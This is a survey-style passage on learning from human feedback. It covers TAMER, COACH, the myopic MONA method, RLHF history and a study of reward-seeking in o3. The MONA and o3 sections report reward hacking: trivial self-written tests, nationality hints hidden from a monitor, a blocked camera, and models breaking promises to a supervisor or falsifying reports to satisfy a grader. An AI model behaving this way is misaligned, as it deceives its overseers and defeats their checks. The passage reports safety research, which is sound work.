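Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form and analysed data from 107 people. Success rates were now similar at every discount factor below 1 and highest at 0.99. They describe this as the first successful case of non-myopic learning from human feedback.

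The far-sighted agents had also learned something about where the goal was. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the route and started them from each of ten squares off that route. Of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. They then blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 agents trained at 0.9 and none of those trained at 0 or 0.7. Some agents may have done better in the first test because they had visited more of the ten squares during training, but that is a less likely explanation for the results with the blocked route.

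This inability to find a way round is the main drawback of myopia. A myopic agent learns what to do in each situation but not the goal of its actions, so the trainer has to "micromanage" it, in Knox and Stone's word, and teach it again when the surroundings change. An agent that has learned the goal could even find a better route than the trainer knows.

VI-TAMER's success depended on the maze being small. An agent can't repeatedly update every state in a large task, so many algorithms, including Sarsa(λ), concentrate on states near the current one. Knox and Stone tested a version of VI-TAMER that did this, again in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99. It took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the original, and was much less likely to reach it ten times (p = 0.0001).

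The researchers again suspected that positive feedback was the cause. All values start at 0. Mostly positive feedback raises the values of the squares around the agent, while distant squares stay at 0 because the agent hasn't updated them. The agent therefore prefers to stay among familiar squares. As a result, the trainer never gets to approve of the last few steps to the goal, and that approval would have drawn the agent there.

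Planning less thoroughly could also help. In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When the task ended at the pit or the goal, the agent that concentrated on nearby squares did better than VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365 for reaching the goal ten times). They suspect it did better because it was worse at finding positive circuits.

Results in Mountain Car were mixed. Knox and Stone reused the 19 old feedback models and made the task continuing for Sarsa(λ). At γ = 0.99, this shortened episodes by an average of 153 time steps, but performance was still poor at discount factors above 0.9. A discount factor of 0.7 had the best average, 8.4 steps faster than a discount factor of 0, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.246). They recommended myopic learning for practical applications and research on far-sighted learning in continuing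 tasks.

### Feedback relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues objected to a different part of TAMER. In their virtual-dog experiment, people rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before, so a model that predicts one fixed rating for each action can't be quite right. They proposed that feedback instead resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

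A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-term value of the action, and V(s) is the value the agent can expect from its current behavior. Suppose that crossing the forbidden squares is worth 0 to the trainer, a safe detour is worth 5 and the best route is worth 10. The detour has an advantage of +5 for a dog that always crosses the forbidden squares, but −5 once the dog has learned the best route. A TAMER agent would receive these as contradictory labels for the same action.

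Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adjusts the probability of each action directly instead of using a feedback model, so approval always makes an action more likely and disapproval always makes it less likely. When the researchers trained a robot with TAMER, a weak reward that followed several strong ones undid their effect, which can't happen with COACH. They also showed mathematically that COACH reaches a policy that no small change can improve, provided the trainer's feedback matches the advantage.

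Their own data support that condition only in part. A dog that keeps behaving passably has an advantage of 0, but participants clearly disapproved of it. On average, they rated it even more harshly than a good dog that got worse, although the difference was not significant. People seem to compare the agent's behaviour both with its past behaviour and with what they want it to do.

The researchers compared COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. One researcher trained it to perform five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder. COACH learned all five, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

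In one of those, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. After TAMER learned about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave one large reward for the whole trip. COACH's setting for large rewards reduced the credit by only 0.01% per step, so an action from 100 steps earlier still received about 99% of the credit. TAMER spread the reward only over actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

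The demonstration used a single trainer, a co-author of the paper, and training techniques that suit COACH. It shows that TAMER's forgetting can matter in practice, but not how often ordinary trainers would run into it. COACH doesn't weaken the case for γ = 0, because the advantage includes an action's future consequences, so COACH relies on the trainer to look ahead just as TAMER does. The two methods differ in what they assume the trainer is comparing the action with.

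### Myopic training as a safety measure

Some AI safety researchers favour myopic training as a way to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with the kind that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. A positive circuit is a simple example. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains a system to maximise only the reward for its current step:

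reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and the overseer can be a person or another AI model. Without the immediate reward, the objective is essentially TAMER's. Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's 2012 discounting paper and COACH but not the original TAMER papers, though they thank Knox for comments. They describe the earlier work as complementary to theirs but not focused on reward hacking.

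Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, two of which used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

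In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model scored +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model beat this average because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor didn't catch the hints. With MONA, the model averaged about 0.4, and switching the nationality on an application barely affected its decisions.

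The third setting was a grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Far-sighted agents learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both, while MONA agents pushed in a single box as intended.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. When approval in the loan task was based on the decision a second, unchanging model made after reading the summary, the hidden references to nationality came back, because they now earned approval immediately. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks sensible before seeing how it turns out.

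The main objection to myopic training is that it places a heavy burden on the overseer, who has to foresee the consequences of each action. Someone who judges a negotiating agent's opening offer, for example, has to predict how the other side will respond. With ordinary training, they could wait for the deal and let the algorithm work out which moves had helped. Predicting consequences is harder when the system is more capable than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA, their myopic training method, would have had great difficulty learning it.

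Critics also doubt that γ = 0 provides much safety by itself. For any approval function M, there is a reward function that makes a far-sighted agent choose exactly the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

If an overseer approves each step of a harmful plan, a myopic agent will learn the plan. It may even learn to reason about the distant future, because that helps it predict what the overseer will approve.

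Defenders reply that the equation leaves out the mistakes people make when they write reward functions. A small error can make a bizarre strategy earn the most reward, and a far-sighted agent will search for that strategy. One program trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person rating each move would be unlikely to have approved of that. The defence is convincing when the overseer understands what the agent is doing, as Knox and Stone's trainers did. It is weaker when the overseer has to rely on the agent's explanation of why a move is good, since the agent can earn approval by being persuasive.

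Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user, and the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring for them. They intended MONA for more capable systems whose reward hacking people might not be able to detect.

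## TAMER's place in the history of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses those predictions as reward. TAMER learned a model of human judgement nine years before the 2017 paper that brought RLHF to deep learning. The citations don't support calling it RLHF's ancestor, however, because the 2017 researchers knew of TAMER but credited other work for their basic approach.

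### Human signals as ordinary reward

Before TAMER, researchers usually used people's feedback directly as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues did this in *Cobot* with a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker feedback. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, about one for every 20 actions.

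Cobot's algorithm credited each signal to the latest action and then to earlier ones, as it would with any other reward. Cobot learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, but its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that an agent was getting worse. Satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback, and others got bored with things they had once liked.

In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal examined in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* whether people use a reward signal the way reinforcement learning algorithms assume. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. Sophie learned with a discount factor of 0.75.

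All but one of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task, but 15 gave rewards for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. They were apparently suggesting what to pick up next, while the algorithm treated the reward as a judgement of what Sophie had just done. Feedback also became more frequent during the first three quarters of the session, whereas feedback to Cobot had become less frequent over time.

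Knox and Stone considered TAMER unique among such systems because it built a separate model of the trainer's feedback, which the agent could keep using after the trainer left.

TAMER wasn't the first method to learn a reward function from a person. Apprenticeship learning, an older method, infers one from demonstrations and then trains the agent on it with reinforcement learning. That training step is closer to RLHF than TAMER's approach, in which the agent acts directly on its predictions of the person's feedback.

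### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER agents relied on features that researchers had designed by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum of these features with a deep neural network that learned from the pixels of the Atari game Bowling. The agent's state was the two latest screen images, which together contain 51,200 numbers.

Fifteen minutes of feedback is very little for training this kind of network, so the researchers trained most of it beforehand. They used images from random play to train this part to compress each state to 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the images. They then used the trainer's feedback to adjust only a small network that turned those 100 numbers into a predicted rating for each of four actions.

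The agent also stored every signal and reused it. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, but the agent updated its model whenever a new signal arrived and also every 10 steps on a sample of stored feedback. This lets the agent learn more from each key press. It also means old feedback keeps influencing the model, which could be a problem if trainers raise their standards.

To allow for reaction time, the researchers assumed that a signal could apply to any action taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. At about 20 steps per second, a single key press could apply to about 76 actions.

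Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15, giving about 1,000 signals. All nine agents at least matched their trainers' scores, and six beat them. On average, the agents overtook the trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in that time. In earlier research, such algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

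Bowling probably suits human feedback unusually well. The score comes only after the ball has rolled down the lane, but a person can see right away when the player is standing in the wrong place. Five other people trained ordinary TAMER agents on the same pixels, and those agents failed too. A weighted sum of raw pixels therefore isn't enough, but we can't tell from this result how ordinary TAMER would have done with well-chosen features.

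### Comparing clips of behaviour

In the main 2017 paper on RLHF, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents that needed far more experience than anyone could watch. Deep TAMER came out after that paper and cites it, so it was a parallel development and not a step between TAMER and RLHF.

A person saw two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them. The reward model gave every step a number and added up the numbers for each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

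P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, the probability is about 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training reduces the gap between the totals or reverses it. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can over time, and people compare new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

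The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons each, and the agents came close to those that learned from the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Some agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one that played Q*bert never got past the first level. The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function.

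Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. When a program instead of people gave perfectly accurate feedback on the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from total scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

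But comparisons can't show where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. In a task that ends, though, the same change can create a positive circuit.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed variable episode endings, because endings reveal information about the task. A simulated robot that fell over received a penalty instead of starting a new episode, and the Atari agents received no signal that a game had ended. Removing the endings also made the tasks close to the continuing tasks that Knox and Stone had used to deal with positive circuits.

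Feedback had to continue during training. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on almost indefinitely.

Warnell and colleagues note that the other 2017 method, by Christiano and colleagues, needs about 10 million steps in a simulator, whereas 15 minutes of Bowling is only about 18,000 steps and Deep TAMER can run on a laptop. But a Deep TAMER trainer has to watch the whole time, while the people comparing clips for Christiano and colleagues saw less than 1% of what their agents did. Comparisons therefore suit an agent that can easily practise in a simulator, and TAMER is more useful for a robot whose experience is hard to collect.

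### From clips to chat assistants

Christiano was also an author of the next two papers in this line. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. The researchers needed only 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue a passage in a positive or descriptive style. For summaries they used 60,000, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the original. Human judges liked the summaries, but the researchers suspected that the judges relied on simple rules of thumb.

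In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then trained models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the models' summaries to ones written by humans. OpenAI used a similar procedure in 2022 for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, and for ChatGPT.

| | TAMER | Christiano and colleagues | InstructGPT-style RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
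| Form of feedback | Key presses that rate recent actions | Choices between two short clips | Rankings of complete responses |
| What the model predicts | The trainer's rating of an action | A reward for each step | One score for a whole response |
| How the agent chooses actions | Takes the action with the highest prediction | Follows a policy trained by reinforcement learning | Follows a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the original model |
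| How far ahead it looks | Only at the current action | Over future steps | To the end of the response |
| Live feedback? | Yes, the trainer watches the agent | Partly, as people compare recorded clips during training | No, people usually rank responses beforehand |

In one respect, chat assistants are closer to TAMER than to the agents trained on clips. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that RLHF for chat assistants treats each response as a complete task. Each response gets one score, with no credit for how the rest of the conversation goes, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 between turns. If a clarifying question will lead to a better answer later, the person ranking the responses has to account for that in the ranking, just as a TAMER trainer has to judge a Tetris move by its likely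 consequences.

Within a single response, RLHF no longer resembles TAMER. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nobody rates the individual tokens. The reward is 0 for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. The reinforcement learning algorithm then has to determine which tokens contributed to that score. TAMER was designed to avoid this kind of long-range credit assignment.

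A TAMER agent can predict the trainer's feedback for every available action and choose the best one in a single line of code. A language model can't check every possible response this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens. Reinforcement learning is a practical way to train the model to produce responses that score well without checking them all.

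### Influence and resemblance

Christiano and colleagues group TAMER with earlier experiments that used real human feedback, and call the algorithms in that group "less similar" to their own. They note that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where an agent could learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits its basic approach to Akrour and colleagues, who asked for preferences between whole trajectories, and says that its way of asking for comparisons closely follows Wilson and colleagues. It presents its main contribution as making human feedback work with deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour.

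The links on TAMER's side are easier to document. Peter Stone co-wrote the Cobot paper, both original TAMER papers and Deep TAMER. Knox and Stone discuss how TAMER differs from the earlier Cobot and Sophie work, and Warnell and colleagues present Deep TAMER as an extension of TAMER. But when Knox, Stone and colleagues analysed the training of chat assistants in 2023, they didn't cite TAMER.

Much of the resemblance between TAMER and RLHF probably comes from the problem they share. Human judgements are scarce, so anyone who wants an agent to learn from them has a good reason to train a model to predict the missing ones. TAMER may also have influenced researchers in ways that citations don't record. On the published evidence, it is an acknowledged predecessor of RLHF but not the source of its main method.

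### What a preference measures

TAMER's designers had to decide whether to treat human feedback as a reward to add up or as a judgement that already took the future into account. Knox and colleagues raise the same question about preferences between clips of behaviour. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Suppose one clip shows a walker taking two steps towards a goal, another shows a walker taking two steps away from it, and each step has a reward of −1. Both clips total −2, but most people would prefer the first.

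Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. The measure is called the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

COACH uses the same formula but compares each action with the agent's current behaviour. The asterisks mean that Q* and V* assume perfect behaviour, so the best action scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0. In the example, the walker takes two steps away and needs two more to get back, so the two decisions have a combined advantage of −4.

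If people do judge this way, the "reward model" in RLHF is estimating the optimal advantage. The agent could then take the action with the highest estimate, which is how a TAMER agent uses its feedback model. Adding up the estimates as though they were rewards would be unnecessary, but harmless if they were exact. The best action has an advantage of 0 in every state, so the agent would make the same choices with any discount factor. This would also explain why training chat assistants with a discount factor of 0 between turns works so well, even though Knox and colleagues could find no justification for it under the usual interpretation.

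In practice, estimates contain errors. If an agent treats the estimates as undiscounted reward, these errors can create positive circuits, which are loops whose rewards add up to more than 0. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will always try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the estimates in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop with the highest total correctly predicted which would do better.

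A program generated the preferences in these experiments by assuming that people judge by optimal advantage. The results therefore show what would follow if people judged this way, but not whether they do. The researchers' evidence about real people comes from their own 2022 study, in which optimal advantage fitted human preferences better than total reward did.

Optimal advantage probably does not fully explain human ratings, at least when they are given live. In the virtual-dog experiment, ratings depended on the dog's past behaviour, which has no effect on a step's optimal advantage.

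### Models that learn what their graders reward

A TAMER agent seeks only predicted approval. That was reasonable in Tetris because the trainer who gave the feedback was also the person the agent was supposed to satisfy. Current language model training often separates these roles. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, an automatic grader scores the output, perhaps by running tests on a program the model wrote. A model that tries to satisfy the grader will behave the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

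Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences.

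In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

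The gaps are more informative than the individual percentages. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, possibly because they mentioned honesty so often.

Højmark and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or company leaders as training went on. The increase was clear on simple Python problems but small or inconsistent on some of the other tasks.

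Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the percentages don't show how often the released model would break a promise. But they suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader even when the grader and the developers disagree. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not fix this, since a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards can score as well as one that does what its developers intend.
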